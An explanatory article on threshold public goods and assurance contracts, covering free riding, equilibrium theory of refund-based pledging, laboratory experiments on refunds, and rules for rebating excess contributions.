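# Threshold public goods, provision points and assurance contracts

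## Goods that exist only when enough people contribute

A threshold public good is open to everyone, whether or not they paid, but it is provided only if total contributions reach a set level. Economists call that level the provision point, threshold or target. A bridge is the usual example, since it carries no traffic if it stops halfway across the river. An assurance contract is a pledge to contribute to such a good that binds only if enough other people pledge too. Economists and political philosophers have studied these contracts since the 1970s as a way for groups to pay for shared goods without taxation, and crowdfunding websites now use the same rule.

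### Public goods and free riding

Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* gives the textbook definition of a public good as one that is non-excludable, meaning that no one can keep a non-payer from using it, and non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everybody else. Kling's comparison with a mobile phone network helps to separate the two properties. The network costs a great deal to build and very little to run afterwards, so one more caller takes almost nothing from the others. But the company can cut off anyone who stops paying, so it can charge. No one can do that with national defence, because either everybody gets it or nobody does.

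When people can't be excluded from a shared good, they can free ride, enjoying it while leaving the cost to others. Paul Samuelson, who gave public goods their modern formulation in 1954, also saw an information problem: each person has an interest in understating what the good is worth to him, or, in the words quoted by the economist Alexander Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), "to give false signals". Samuelson concluded that no decentralised price system could find the right amount to supply. In 1965 Mancur Olson extended this pessimism to groups in general. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012) summarises his thesis that rational, self-interested people will not act in their group's interest unless someone coerces them or offers them some other inducement.

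The trouble is worst where a good grows a little with every dollar. Suppose ten neighbours can enlarge a park, and each dollar spent adds 12.5 cents of value for every one of them. A dollar then yields $1.25 across the group, so enlarging the park is worth the money. But a neighbour who gives a dollar gets back only 12.5 cents, so he loses 87.5 cents whatever the others do. Theory predicts that people will give nothing towards such a good when contributions are voluntary (Li, Anderson and Swallow, 2012, *Uniform Price Mechanisms for Threshold Public Goods Provision*).

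Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, explain that contributions can sustain the efficient amount of a public good only if a small cut in one person's contribution causes a large drop in the good. At the efficient size, the last dollar spent is worth a dollar to all the users together, and therefore less than a dollar to any one of them. If a contributor can take back a dollar and the good shrinks by only a dollar's worth, he gains by doing so. A provision point prevents this, at least when the total exactly meets the target, because the bridge is then not built if anyone withdraws a dollar.

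Some goods have a threshold by nature. Tabarrok's favourite example is a dike on a flooding plain, which holds the river back at six feet and is useless at five. In other cases an organiser has to declare a threshold. Li and colleagues list bridges, parks and schools as the standard examples, along with public radio, hospital buildings and conservation projects. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of the philosopher David Schmidtz's book *The Limits of Government*, instead treats a park as a good that can come in any amount, and contrasts it with a welcome sign on the road into an imaginary town, where the sensible quantity is one or none. The two classifications are compatible because a town can fix the size of a park, price it and announce that sum as the target. But someone must choose the size, and reaching the target shows only that people preferred this park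 at this price to no park.

### The basic model

The standard model has n people and one good that either exists or does not. Bagnoli and Lipman use a streetlight. Person i has wealth w_i and values the light at v_i. The light costs C. Each person contributes an amount g_i, which may be zero, and a collector builds the light if and only if the sum of all the g_i is at least C. Otherwise the collector returns the money. Each person's position at the end is then:

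- w_i − g_i + v_i, if the contributions reach C;
- w_i, if they fall short.

Without the money-back guarantee, the second line would read w_i − g_i. The light is worth building when the sum of the v_i exceeds C, and the question is whether people who decide separately will pay for it. Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which they concede is a very strong assumption.

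Tabarrok gives an example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). A good costs $800, and ten people each value it at $100, for a total of $1,000. If each pays $80, each is $20 better off.

Now suppose that one of them must decide whether to pay his $80 with no promise of getting it back, and that the project needs all ten payments. Let p be the probability that the other nine all pay. He gains $20 with probability p and loses $80 otherwise, so his expected gain is 20p − 80(1 − p), or 100p − 80. He should pay only if p is above 0.8. This is demanding because if each of the nine decides independently, he has to be about 97.6 per cent sure of every one of them. A person who values the good at more than his share and has no wish to cheat anybody can therefore still sensibly keep his money.

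Under an assurance contract, he gets his $80 back if the total falls short. His expected gain becomes 20p, which is never negative, so he no longer needs to be confident in his neighbours. Lee stresses this feature. Legal scholars had mostly hoped to solve such problems by changing what people expect of one another, through communication, norms or a well-publicised rule. A conditional guarantee instead changes the payoffs directly, and expectations change as a result.

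### From announcement to collection

In an assurance contract, an organiser announces the good, the target, the deadline, the amount asked of each person (which may be left open), and what will happen on success and on failure. People who might benefit then pledge by signing a paper, authorising a payment or depositing money. If the pledges reach the target by the deadline, they become binding, and the organiser collects the money and must deliver the good. Otherwise, the organiser releases everyone from their pledges and returns any deposits.

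Fundable, an early crowdfunding site, automated these steps. According to Marginal Revolution's 2005 post *Assurance Contracts*, the company held contributions in escrow, as a third party, until the outcome was clear. It then paid the group's leader if the group had met its goal and returned the money if not.

The condition in a pledge can be something other than a sum of money. Schmidtz's version, which the review quotes, binds a signer only if the rest of the group agrees to contribute enough for the project's return to exceed that signer's own cost. Pledges could in principle add up to a substantial amount and still bind no one, if that amount would not achieve anything. In Tabarrok's dike story, the mayor asks for labour, so the condition is a number of workers.

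In every version, the signers must trust the organiser to release them if the threshold isn't met and to provide the good if it is. Tabarrok simply assumes an enforceable contract. Lee treats the guarantor's credibility as one of the factors that decide whether such guarantees work at all, which seems more useful, since an escrow account or a court is not always available.

### Two reasons to hold back

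People who want a shared good may withhold their money because they fear that too few others will give and their own contribution will be wasted. They may also withhold it because they expect the good to exist anyway, which makes paying seem foolish, and unfair when their neighbours enjoy it for nothing.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of the dike to distinguish the two. The table shows one townsman's payoffs under three sets of rules, depending on what the other residents do.

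| Rule and choice | Others do not work | Others work |
|---|---|---|
| No contract: stay home | 0 | 950 |
| No contract: work | −100 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough sign up: stay home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough sign up: sign | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs: refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs: sign | 0 | 900 |

With no contract, staying home is better in both columns, so the plain floods. In the left-hand column, no one else is working, so the townsman stays home to avoid losing 100 on a dike that will not hold. In the right-hand column, the dike will stand without him, so he free rides and saves 50.

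Tabarrok imagines a town where every resident refuses on principle to free ride, but no one knows this about the others. Each would work if he expected the rest to work. If each expects the rest to stay home, no one works, and the town floods even though it has no free riders. Lee makes the same point with the assurance game, a standard model in which two players both do best by cooperating but each does badly by cooperating alone. When they fail to cooperate, it is because they are uncertain about each other, even though neither wants to take advantage.

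The mayor's promise to start only if enough workers gather changes the −100 payoff to 0, so residents no longer need to fear that signing will be a waste. The right-hand column is unchanged, with 950 for staying home and 900 for signing. Tabarrok accepts that altruism or fear of the neighbours' disapproval may persuade people to sign despite the gap of 50, but with these payoffs a selfish resident still stays home.

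That conclusion is a little too bleak, because two columns leave out the most important case for a threshold good, where the others have come close to the target without reaching it. The example of ten neighbours and an $800 good shows all three situations. Each neighbour's situation depends on the total that the other nine have pledged.

If the others have pledged less than $700, the gap is more than the $100 that the good is worth to him, and he will not fill it. A smaller donation would be lost unless it is refunded, in which case it costs him nothing. If they have pledged between $700 and $800, he can complete the sum for less than $100. He is pivotal, meaning that his decision settles whether the good exists, and he gains by giving. If they have pledged $800 or more, the good will exist without him, and he loses every dollar he adds.

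The assurance contract makes it harmless to pledge when the total ends up below $700, but it does nothing about a total of $800 or more. If nine neighbours pledge $89 each, for a total of $801, each of them gains $11, while the tenth gains $100 for doing nothing. If two of the ten had held back, the pledges would have stopped at $712, and either of the two would have paid the missing $88 had he been sure that the other would not. So the contract leaves room for bluffing and waiting even among people who all want the good, and the same terms can lead to success or failure.

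A rule that everyone must sign closes this gap by making everyone pivotal, so the free rider's 950 does not appear in the last two rows of the table. Schmidtz proposed such a unanimity clause. It works in theory, but a single refusal stops the project, whether the reason is stubbornness, a mistake or a real lack of interest in the good. A real lack of interest is also hard to tell from free riding. The review of Schmidtz's book adds that if the organiser can offer a new contract without those who refused, a resident who wants the good has a reason to refuse the first time and let the others pay in the second round. The clause therefore needs an organiser who can credibly promise to ask only once.

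### Where the idea came from

David Hume described the problem in 1739, long before assurance contracts existed, in a passage that Tabarrok quotes for Cato Unbound. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, Hume observed, because each sees that failing to do his part would mean "the abandoning of the whole project". He thought a thousand people could never manage it, since each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. In the model's terms, each of the two neighbours knows he is pivotal, while hardly anyone in a large group is. Hume concluded that governments should build bridges and harbours.

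Tabarrok traces the modern line of work to Amartya Sen, who in 1967 pointed out that what looked like a single dilemma contained two separate problems. Tabarrok also names Brubaker's *Free Ride, Free Revelation, or Golden Rule?* (1975) as an early case for using assurance contracts to pay for public goods. In 1984 Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal formally analysed the choice facing contributors who could only give or not give. One of their examples was a collection for an office coffee club, with refunds if it came up short. Bagnoli and Lipman then let people give any amount. They proved that, with full information and a fairly exacting standard of rational play, contributions add up to exactly the cost whenever the good is worth more than it costs. The result was surprising for such a simple scheme, because until then economists had reached full efficiency mostly with elaborate procedures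 that seemed to need a central authority. In a 1991 book, Schmidtz used assurance contracts to argue that if people can fund a public good by conditional pledge, the need for public goods does not by itself justify making them pay.

Tabarrok's 1998 paper, published well before crowdfunding was a common idea, proposed paying a bonus to people who had pledged if a campaign failed. The bonus was meant to cure the free riding that the plain assurance contract leaves in place. Fundable was operating by 2005, and sites such as Kickstarter later popularized the plain contract. In 2017 Tabarrok wrote that crowdfunding contracts had raised billions of dollars, and he repeated that they address contributors' fear of wasting their money but do not fully solve free riding.

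Commercial sites faced the second problem, free riding, less often because many of them sold things that non-payers could not have. Groupon, which Lee discusses at length, offered discounts that took effect only once enough customers had signed up, and returned the money if too few did. Customers who stayed out got no discount, so they only had to consider whether enough others would join. Residents behind Tabarrok's dike, by contrast, stay dry whether or not they helped build it.

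## Why the same offer can succeed or fail

Game theorists predict what people will do in a collection like the one for the streetlight by looking for equilibria, which are sets of choices in which no one would gain by changing only their own. With a money-back guarantee, the collection has many equilibria. The group gets the light in some of them and not in others, even though the people, the cost and the rules are the same.

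### The equilibria of the contribution game

If the ten neighbours can each pledge any amount toward a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of them, pledges of $80 each form an equilibrium. A neighbour who took back a dollar would stop the project and lose his $20 gain, and one who added a dollar would waste it. The same reasoning applies to any set of pledges that adds up to $800 with no one pledging more than $100. Five neighbours could pledge $95 and the other five $65. Eight could pledge the full $100 while two pledge nothing, since the eight would be no better off if they withdrew. In the notation of the streetlight example, Bagnoli and Lipman show that pledges form an equilibrium whenever they sum to C and no g_i exceeds v_i. A total above C is never an equilibrium if the collector keeps the excess, because anyone who has pledged could take back a dollar and still have the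 good.

There are also equilibria in which the collection fails. In one, no one pledges anything, since no neighbour will fill a gap of more than $100 alone. The collection can also fail with a total close to the target. If everyone pledges $77, the total is $770, which is $30 short. To close that gap alone, a neighbour would have to pledge $107, which is more than the good is worth to him, so no one can gain by changing only his own pledge. Pledges of $78 each are not an equilibrium, because the gap is then $20 and a neighbour could close it by pledging $98 and still gain $2. In general, a set of pledges that falls short of the target is an equilibrium if, for every person i, the amount still missing after everyone else's pledges is at least v_i.

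Every neighbour does at least as well under any of the successful splits as when the collection fails, and the group is $200 better off. All ten therefore have a reason to want success, but they disagree about who should pay. Alberti and Cartwright (2010) describe this in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* as a coordination problem with a conflict of interest. An equal split is a natural focal point, an obvious choice that people may settle on without discussing it. But it is only one of many equilibria, and when people value the good unequally, an equal share may be more than the good is worth to some of them.

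### Bagnoli and Lipman's result

These failures are not stable, because with a refund a person loses nothing by having pledged more if the total still falls short. Suppose everyone pledges $77, but each person allows a tiny chance that one of the other nine will mistakenly pledge $90. If that happens, the nine pledge $706 between them, and a person who pledged $94 brings the total to $800 and gains $6. If no one makes a mistake, his $94 is refunded. The higher pledge costs him money only if the other nine raise at least $723 without him, which takes two or more mistakes at once, provided that no one ever pledges as much as $100. So he should pledge more than $77, and the group does not stay at $77 each.

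Game theorists call an equilibrium perfect if each person's choice is still best when there is some small probability that the others make mistakes. Bagnoli and Lipman found that this test alone does not rule out every outcome in which the good goes unfunded. In their example, put here in dollars, a light costs $100 and two people value it at $60 each. Suppose both pledge nothing, and each thinks that if the other makes a mistake, it will almost certainly be to pay the full $100. Then neither has a reason to pledge, because the only likely mistake would provide the light for free.

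Bagnoli and Lipman consider such accidents implausible, since no one would pay $100 for a light worth $60 to him. That pledge is dominated, meaning that some other pledge does at least as well whatever the other person does, and sometimes better. They therefore remove dominated pledges before applying the test for mistakes. In the example, neither person will now pledge as much as $60, so a pledge of $40 or less can never complete the sum, and each must pledge more than $40. Either person could then close any remaining gap by pledging less than $60 in total, so the only equilibria left are those in which the pledges add up to exactly $100.

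They prove that, under this stricter standard, the contribution game "fully implements the core", meaning that its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes in the core. An outcome is in the core if no group of people, using only its own money, could arrange something that all its members like at least as well and some like better. For a light worth more than it costs, the core contains every outcome in which people pay exactly the cost, no one pays more than his value, and no one receives money. A neighbour who had to pay $110 for a $100 benefit would do better on his own, and if someone received money from the collection, the others would do better without him. The theorem therefore guarantees that the group gets the light, but it does not determine who pays for it. For example, the split in which eight neighbours pay $100 each and two pay nothing is also in the core.

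Besides full information, the theorem assumes that people avoid dominated pledges and allow for others' mistakes. It also assumes an equilibrium, in which each person has correctly forecast the others' pledges. Under these assumptions funding cannot fail, but the theorem does not explain how strangers come to forecast the same split of the cost. Two reasonable people who aim for different splits can pledge too little between them.

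Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that each person settles on one definite amount. Even in their own example, the pledges can fall short if people may choose at random between amounts. Suppose each of the two people pledges $45 with probability two thirds and $55 with probability one third. A pledge of $55 always completes the sum and gains the pledger $5. A pledge of $45 gains $15, but only when the other person pledges $55, which happens one time in three, so it also gains $5 on average. No other amount does better, and neither of these is dominated. Yet four times in nine both people pledge $45 and get no light.

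The result also depends on the good having a single size. Suppose that two people each value a first light at $100 and a second at $70, and that one light costs $100 and two cost $230. They should buy both, because the second adds $140 of value for an extra $130. But then at least one of them pays $115 or more, and he could cut his payment by $100 and still leave enough for one light. He would save $100 and lose only the second light, which is worth $70 to him. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting in rounds, one light at a time, so that each light has its own threshold. Their solution requires a stricter test of rationality.

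### When people can only say yes or no

Many campaigns ask for a fixed sum, so people can only accept or refuse. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed this case. Suppose ten people each value a good at $100, and providing it takes at least six pledges of $60. Those who pledge pay only if the threshold is met.

It is an equilibrium for exactly six people to pledge. Each of the six gains $40 and would lose it by dropping out, while the other four enjoy the full $100 for free. There are 210 ways of choosing the six. With a refund, it is also an equilibrium for four or fewer to pledge, since one more pledge would not be enough, and this can happen in 386 ways. Five pledges are not an equilibrium, because any of the five people who refused would gain $40 by joining. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that a refund keeps every such equilibrium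 that exists without one and may add others. Without a refund, the only equilibrium in this example where the offer fails is the one where no one pledges.

People can't tell from the offer whether they belong to the six or to the four. If the ten are strangers with no way to assign these roles, it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which they all behave alike. All ten pledging is not an equilibrium, because each would then prefer to drop out. They can all refuse, or they can all pledge with the same probability p, which is called a symmetric mixed equilibrium. No one has to choose at random for this to apply, since p can be each person's estimate of the chance that any other person will pledge.

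A person will choose at random between pledging and refusing only if both are worth the same to him. The table shows his gains and the probabilities calculated below.

| Pledges among the other nine | Probability | Gain if he pledges | Gain if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 0.687 | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly five | 0.188 | $40 | $0 |
| Six or more | 0.125 | $40 | $100 |

He is pivotal only when exactly five of the others pledge. In that case his pledge brings the good into existence and he gains $40 by making it. When six or more others pledge, he would have had the good anyway, and pledging costs him $60. With four or fewer, his choice makes no difference. He is therefore indifferent when

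40 × Pr(exactly five) = 60 × Pr(six or more).

If each of the other nine pledges independently with probability p, the probability that exactly k of them do is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine, times p^k (1 − p)^(9−k). There are 126 ways to choose five, 84 to choose six, 36 to choose seven, 9 to choose eight and 1 to choose all nine. Writing x for the odds p/(1 − p) and dividing out the common terms leaves

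84x + 36x² + 9x³ + x⁴ = 84.

The solution is x ≈ 0.728, so p ≈ 0.42. The ten people then make 4.2 pledges on average, when the good needs six.

The group provides the good if a given person pledges and at least five others do, or if he refuses and at least six others do. The probability is 0.421 × 0.313 + 0.579 × 0.125, or about 0.204. Each person gains $12.50 on average, compared with $64 if exactly six people had pledged.

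The test for mistakes is less reassuring here. It rules out the 386 failures, since someone who expects too few pledges loses nothing by adding his own and might turn out to be the sixth. But it doesn't rule out the mixed equilibrium, where people already pledge and refuse with substantial probability, so small mistakes add nothing new, and neither choice is dominated.

Larger groups succeed much less often. With 100 people, 60 necessary pledges and the same values, each person pledges with probability 0.38, and the group succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts. Real campaigns with many more pledgers do succeed, so their supporters must be relying on something the symmetric model leaves out, such as a running total or some sense of who is expected to give.

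### When values are private

People seldom know what a shared good is worth to their neighbours. Bagnoli and Lipman expected this to lead to too little provision, because each person would weigh a smaller payment against a lower chance of getting the good.

Two neighbours want a light that costs $100. Each values it at either $90 or $30, with equal probability, and only he knows which. The light is worth having unless both values are $30, which happens one time in four. If values were public, a $90 neighbour and a $30 neighbour could pay $75 and $25. With private values, no equilibrium supplies the light every time it is worth having. A $30 neighbour will never pay more than $30, so a $90 neighbour would always have to pledge at least $70, and he would gain at most $20. But if the other neighbour also pledges at least $70 when his value is $90, a $90 neighbour who pledges only $30 gets the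 light half the time, for an average gain of $30. In one equilibrium, each neighbour pledges $50 if his value is $90 and nothing if it is $30, so they get the light one time in four.

Malueg (2009) calls the version with refunds the subscription game and notes that economists understand it well under full information but find it harder to analyze when values are private. According to Barbieri and Malueg (2019), Menezes and colleagues proved in 2001 that the game is inefficient by the usual standard. Barbieri and Malueg add that papers on private values find many equilibria and mostly consider only simple distributions of values because the mathematics is so hard. In *An experimental comparison of collective choice procedures for excludable public goods*, Gailmard and Palfrey (2005) call an equilibrium "trivial" if the good is never provided, whatever people's values are. The same offer can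 therefore always fail in one equilibrium and sometimes succeed in another.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, prove that a campaign that runs over time and publishes its total also has some equilibria with a positive chance of success and others with none, although paying pledgers a bonus if the campaign fails can remove those with no chance of success. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that uncertainty about the cost can also cause underprovision in every equilibrium.

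Slight uncertainty about values does less harm. Bagnoli and Lipman point out that each of their successful equilibria is close to an equilibrium of a game in which people are only slightly unsure of one another's values. Their theorem is therefore a reasonable guide for housemates buying a television, but probably a poor one for a city.

### What laboratory groups do

Experimenters can set what a good is worth to each person, which no one can observe in a real town. They give each subject some money and tell them how much they will receive if the group's fund reaches the target. Bagnoli and McKee (1991) ran such experiments with small groups, full information, a money-back guarantee and unequal values. Rondeau, Schulze and Poe (1999), in *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods*, report that these subjects pledged on average 78.7 per cent of their value in the first round. In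 other experiments with a provision point, first-round pledges ranged from about 40 to 85 per cent of value.

Whether 78.7 per cent is enough depends on how far the group's total value exceeds the cost. Experimenters measure this with the step return, which is total value divided by cost, or nV/C when n people each value the good at V and it costs C. For the ten neighbours, it is 1,000/800, or 1.25, so they must pledge 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of what the good is worth to them. If they pledged at the same rate as Bagnoli and McKee's subjects, they would raise $787, which is $13 too little. If the good cost $400, the step return would be 2.5, and 40 per cent would be enough.

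In Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem, the group always succeeds if the step return is above 1, so raising it further makes no difference. Alberti and Cartwright cite Croson and Marks's 2000 meta-analysis of earlier experiments for the finding that groups in the laboratory typically succeed only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. They report that a higher step return went with a higher success rate, both in that meta-analysis and in later work. The net return, a person's value minus an equal share of the cost, is $20 for each of the ten neighbours. Groups with a high net return seem to do worse in the first rounds but better once they have gained experience, possibly because a larger surplus gives people more to argue over until they settle on a split.

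Private information has reduced success in experiments less than theory suggests. Gailmard and Palfrey cite a 1999 experiment by Croson and Marks that found no significant difference in success between groups with complete and incomplete information. Rondeau and colleagues hid both the other subjects' values and the target from students at Cornell University. They refunded pledges if a group missed the target and shared out any excess in proportion to pledges. Three groups of six pledged 66.7 per cent of their total value, while a class of fifty pledged 107.1 per cent.

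The comparison is not clean, because the class played once for four times the money, while the small groups knew they would play again. Still, the larger group showed no sign of the collapse that the yes-or-no calculation predicts for 100 people. Equilibrium theory does not explain such generosity either. Rondeau and colleagues point out that when a good is worth more than it costs, everyone pledging their full value is not an equilibrium, because anyone could pledge a little less and the group would still reach the target.

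In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) found that groups playing only once also often failed to coordinate, and that thresholds imposed from outside were at best ineffective and often made things worse. This is compatible with earlier findings that a threshold raises contributions. Gailmard and Palfrey cite experiments in which a higher target raised more money from the group but made success less likely.

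Alberti and Cartwright tested whether a group's success depends on how much money its members have. They put 120 participants at the University of Kent into groups of five, which stayed together for 25 rounds. Contributions were refunded if a group missed its target, but any excess over the target was not returned. They kept the step return constant and varied how much money each subject had relative to the target. Groups succeeded least often when members had a moderate amount of money, and more often when they had either little or a lot.

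The outcome depends on whether each member is pivotal, meaning that the group can't reach its goal without them. When members have little money, the group needs nearly all of it, so no one can free ride. If each person has exactly their share of the cost, they can pledge it all without risk, because they get it back if anyone else holds out. When members have plenty, each needs to give only a small part of it, or a few can pay for the rest. When they have a moderate amount, the group needs a substantial sum from most people but can do without any particular one. Members are then most tempted to wait for others, and groups in that position succeeded less often as the rounds went by.

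## Refunds when the target is missed, rebates when it is passed

The groups at the University of Kent got their money back when they missed the target, but lost whatever they had pledged above it. A refund returns pledges when the total falls short of the target, and a rebate returns some or all of the excess when the total passes it. An organiser can adopt either rule without the other. Both change how much a person could lose by pledging, without changing what the good costs or what it is worth to anyone.

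### The same game without a refund

In the example of the ten neighbours and the $800 good worth $100 to each of them, the successful equilibria stay the same if the organiser keeps the money from a failed collection, but only one failing equilibrium remains. Pledges of $77 each, $30 short in total, were an equilibrium with a refund. Without a refund, each neighbour would lose $77 on a project that will not happen, so he is better off withdrawing his pledge. The same is true of anyone who gives to a collection that will fall short, so the only failing equilibrium left is the one in which nobody gives anything.

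A refund adds equilibria in which the target is missed, infinitely many of them if people can pledge any amount. Their number alone doesn't count against refunds, because these failures differ in how strongly they discourage anyone from giving. If nobody else gives and there is no refund, a neighbour who puts in $10 loses it. This equilibrium is strict, meaning that anyone who departs from it alone does worse. With a refund, the neighbour gets his $10 back, so he can try to start the collection at no cost. For this reason, Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, predicted that a refund would make groups less likely to sink to zero contributions.

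Without a refund, a person also needs some confidence that the others will contribute. Each neighbour had to be more than 80 per cent sure that the rest would, because he was risking $80 for a good worth $100 to him. In general, someone who pays c towards a good worth R to him needs the probability that the others contribute enough to be above c/R. In each experiment, this ratio shows how much confidence a refund has to replace.

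### What refunds did in the laboratory

David Schmidtz, the philosopher who proposed the unanimity clause, tested the refund with Isaac and Walker in 1989, in *The assurance problem in a laboratory market*. According to Cadsby and Maynes, a group of four had to give at least 108, 216 or 248 tokens, depending on the version. Once it did, each member received 0.3 tokens for every token the group had given. Without a refund, the size of the target seemed to make no difference by the later rounds. With a refund, groups provided the good much more often at the middle target, and the improvement was greatest at the highest target.

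Cadsby and Maynes explain that a higher target did not harm unprotected groups because the reward rose with it, and the larger gain offset the larger sum at stake. A member who paid an equal share gained 5.4 tokens at the lowest target, 10.8 at the middle one and 12.4 at the highest. The ratio c/R also supports this explanation, since it was 0.25/0.3, or about 83 per cent, at every target.

Cadsby and Maynes varied the target and the reward separately. They ran 45 sessions with students at York University and the University of Guelph in Canada. In each session, ten students received 10 tokens each per round and played for 25 rounds, or 14 in a few sessions. The target was 25, 50 or 75 tokens. If the group reached it, every member received the same reward, and any excess was lost. After each round the students learned the group's total but not who had given what. In 33 sessions they could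 give any number of their tokens, and in the other 12 they had to give all or none.

The table counts the rounds in which groups reached the target. It covers the sessions in which students could give any amount and Cadsby and Maynes offered the same reward with and without a refund.

| Target | Reward to each member | Successes without a refund | Successes with a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 3 of 39 (8%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
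| 25 | 20 | 25 of 39 (64%) | 22 of 39 (56%) |
| 50 | 7.5 | 0 of 50 (0%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| 50 | 11 | 9 of 75 (12%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| 50 | 20 | 13 of 64 (20%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| 50 | 30 | 12 of 50 (24%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| 75 | 10 | 2 of 25 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| 75 | 22.5 | 0 of 25 (0%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| 75 | 32.5 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

Single rows are weak evidence because most of them rest on one or two groups, and a group's 25 rounds are not independent of one another. For instance, of the two groups that played for a reward of 30 without a refund, one succeeded 11 times and the other once. In the less successful group, one student never gave anything and another gave about a third of a token per round. The overall pattern is clearer, as the refund made no reliable difference at the lowest target but helped at the higher ones. In regressions that control for the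 reward, Cadsby and Maynes estimate that a refund raised the group's giving in the last five rounds by about 24 tokens when the target was 50 and by about 60 when it was 75. Their estimate of 7 tokens for the lowest target is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Cadsby and Maynes compare a target of 25 tokens with a reward of 5, a target of 50 with a reward of 7.5, and a target of 75 with a reward of 10. In all three cases, a member who contributes an equal share gains 2.5 tokens if the target is met. Without a refund, though, contributing is worthwhile only if he is at least 50 per cent sure that the others will give enough in the first case, 67 per cent in the second and 75 per cent in the third. These percentages are the ratio c/R, his contribution divided by his reward. The ratio accounts for the finding that higher targets reduced giving in groups without a refund but had no significant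 effect in groups with one.

A refund also helped students who had to give all or nothing. When the target was 50 and the rewards were 11, 20 or 30, they reached the target in 9 of 139 rounds without a refund and in 22 of 75 with one. Cadsby and Maynes cite an earlier all-or-nothing experiment, by Dawes and colleagues in 1986, as showing a benefit from refunds, but Rondeau and colleagues report that it found no improvement.

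### What a refund leaves undone

A comparison of two of Cadsby and Maynes's sessions, both with a target of 50 and a reward of 7.5, shows that a refund kept contributions from collapsing. The group without a refund gave an average of 39 tokens per round in the first five rounds, 11.4 in the next five, and almost nothing by the end. The group with a refund began at 45.5 and averaged 49.2 over the last five rounds.

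Yet the second group reached the target in only 7 of its 25 rounds. Another protected group, with a target of 75 and a reward of 10, gave 72 tokens on average and succeeded twice. Members kept trying to pay a little less than their share. In an unprotected group this frightens the others into giving nothing, but protected members can safely try again, so the total stays just under the target. Cadsby and Maynes noticed that groups often hit the target exactly and then moved off it, especially when the split was unequal. They presume that some members were trying to make others pay more.

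A refund thus removes the fear of wasting money but doesn't settle the dispute over who pays. Larger rewards helped with that, as the rows for a target of 50 show. Tabarrok's bonus for people who pledge to a failed campaign is another attempt to settle it.

### Five ways to handle an excess

A refund also doesn't help someone who fears the group will raise too much. Adding $10 makes success more likely, but if he is unsure what the others will pledge, he may find afterwards that the good would have been funded without it. An organiser can reduce this loss by giving back the excess. Suppose ten people have pledged $360 towards a good that costs $300, leaving $60 over. These are the main rules economists have studied for returning it.

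- No rebate. The organiser keeps the $60. In a laboratory, the experimenter simply discards it.
- Proportional rebate. Each person's share of the excess equals his share of the pledges. Someone who pledged $36 gave a tenth of the $360, so he gets back $6 and ends up paying $30.
- Utilisation rebate. The organiser spends the $60 on more of the good.
- Winner-takes-all. The organiser draws one name, and that person receives the whole $60. Everyone may have the same chance, or the chance may be proportional to the pledge. In the proportional version, the person who pledged $36 has one chance in ten.
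- Uniform price cap. The organiser sets a ceiling at which the payments come to exactly $300. People who pledged more than the ceiling pay the ceiling, and the rest pay their full pledges.

The table applies two of these rules to one possible set of ten pledges. With no rebate, everyone would pay the amount in the first column.

| Pledge | Payment with a proportional rebate | Payment with a uniform price cap |
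|---|---|---|
| $66 | $55.00 | $36 |
| $56 | $46.67 | $36 |
| $46 | $38.33 | $36 |
| $36 (three people) | $30.00 each | $36 each |
| $30 | $25.00 | $30 |
| $24 | $20.00 | $24 |
| $18 | $15.00 | $18 |
| $12 | $10.00 | $12 |
| Total: $360 | $300 | $300 |

The proportional rebate returns a sixth of each person's pledge, while the price cap returns the whole $60 to the three people who pledged most. Li and colleagues, who devised the cap, also tested a stricter version called the uniform price auction, in which everyone who pays pays the same price and people who pledged less than that price pay nothing. The ten pledges in the table would fail under it. A price of $30 needs ten payers, but only seven people pledged that much. A price of $33.33 needs nine payers, but only six people pledged enough. Higher prices don't work either, so the group goes without the good even though it pledged $60 more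 than the cost.

Someone deciding how much to pledge has to consider what an extra dollar will cost him if the group turns out not to need it. Economists call this cost the marginal penalty. With no rebate, it is a full dollar. With a proportional rebate, a person who pledges b while the others pledge O pays C × b/(b + O), where C is the cost of the good, so an extra dollar costs him about C × O/(b + O)². For the person who pledged $36, this is 300 × 324/360², or 75 cents. With the price cap, an extra dollar costs nothing to someone at or above the ceiling and a full dollar to someone below it.

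In theory, these differences should not affect what groups achieve. Bagnoli and Lipman argued that their result holds under any rebate that never returns more than a dollar for an extra dollar pledged. By that argument, groups with no rebate, a proportional rebate or a price cap all end up paying exactly the cost. If the rules lead to different results in experiments, the reason must be how people act when they can't predict one another.

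### How much money each rule raises

Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, compared no rebate, a proportional rebate and a utilisation rebate. All members of a group valued the good equally, and everyone knew this. Groups reached an equilibrium significantly more often with no rebate than with either rebate. Li and colleagues report rates of 34 per cent with no rebate and 7 per cent with a proportional rebate. This makes sense, since a group that overshoots has more reason to reduce its pledges when it loses the whole excess.

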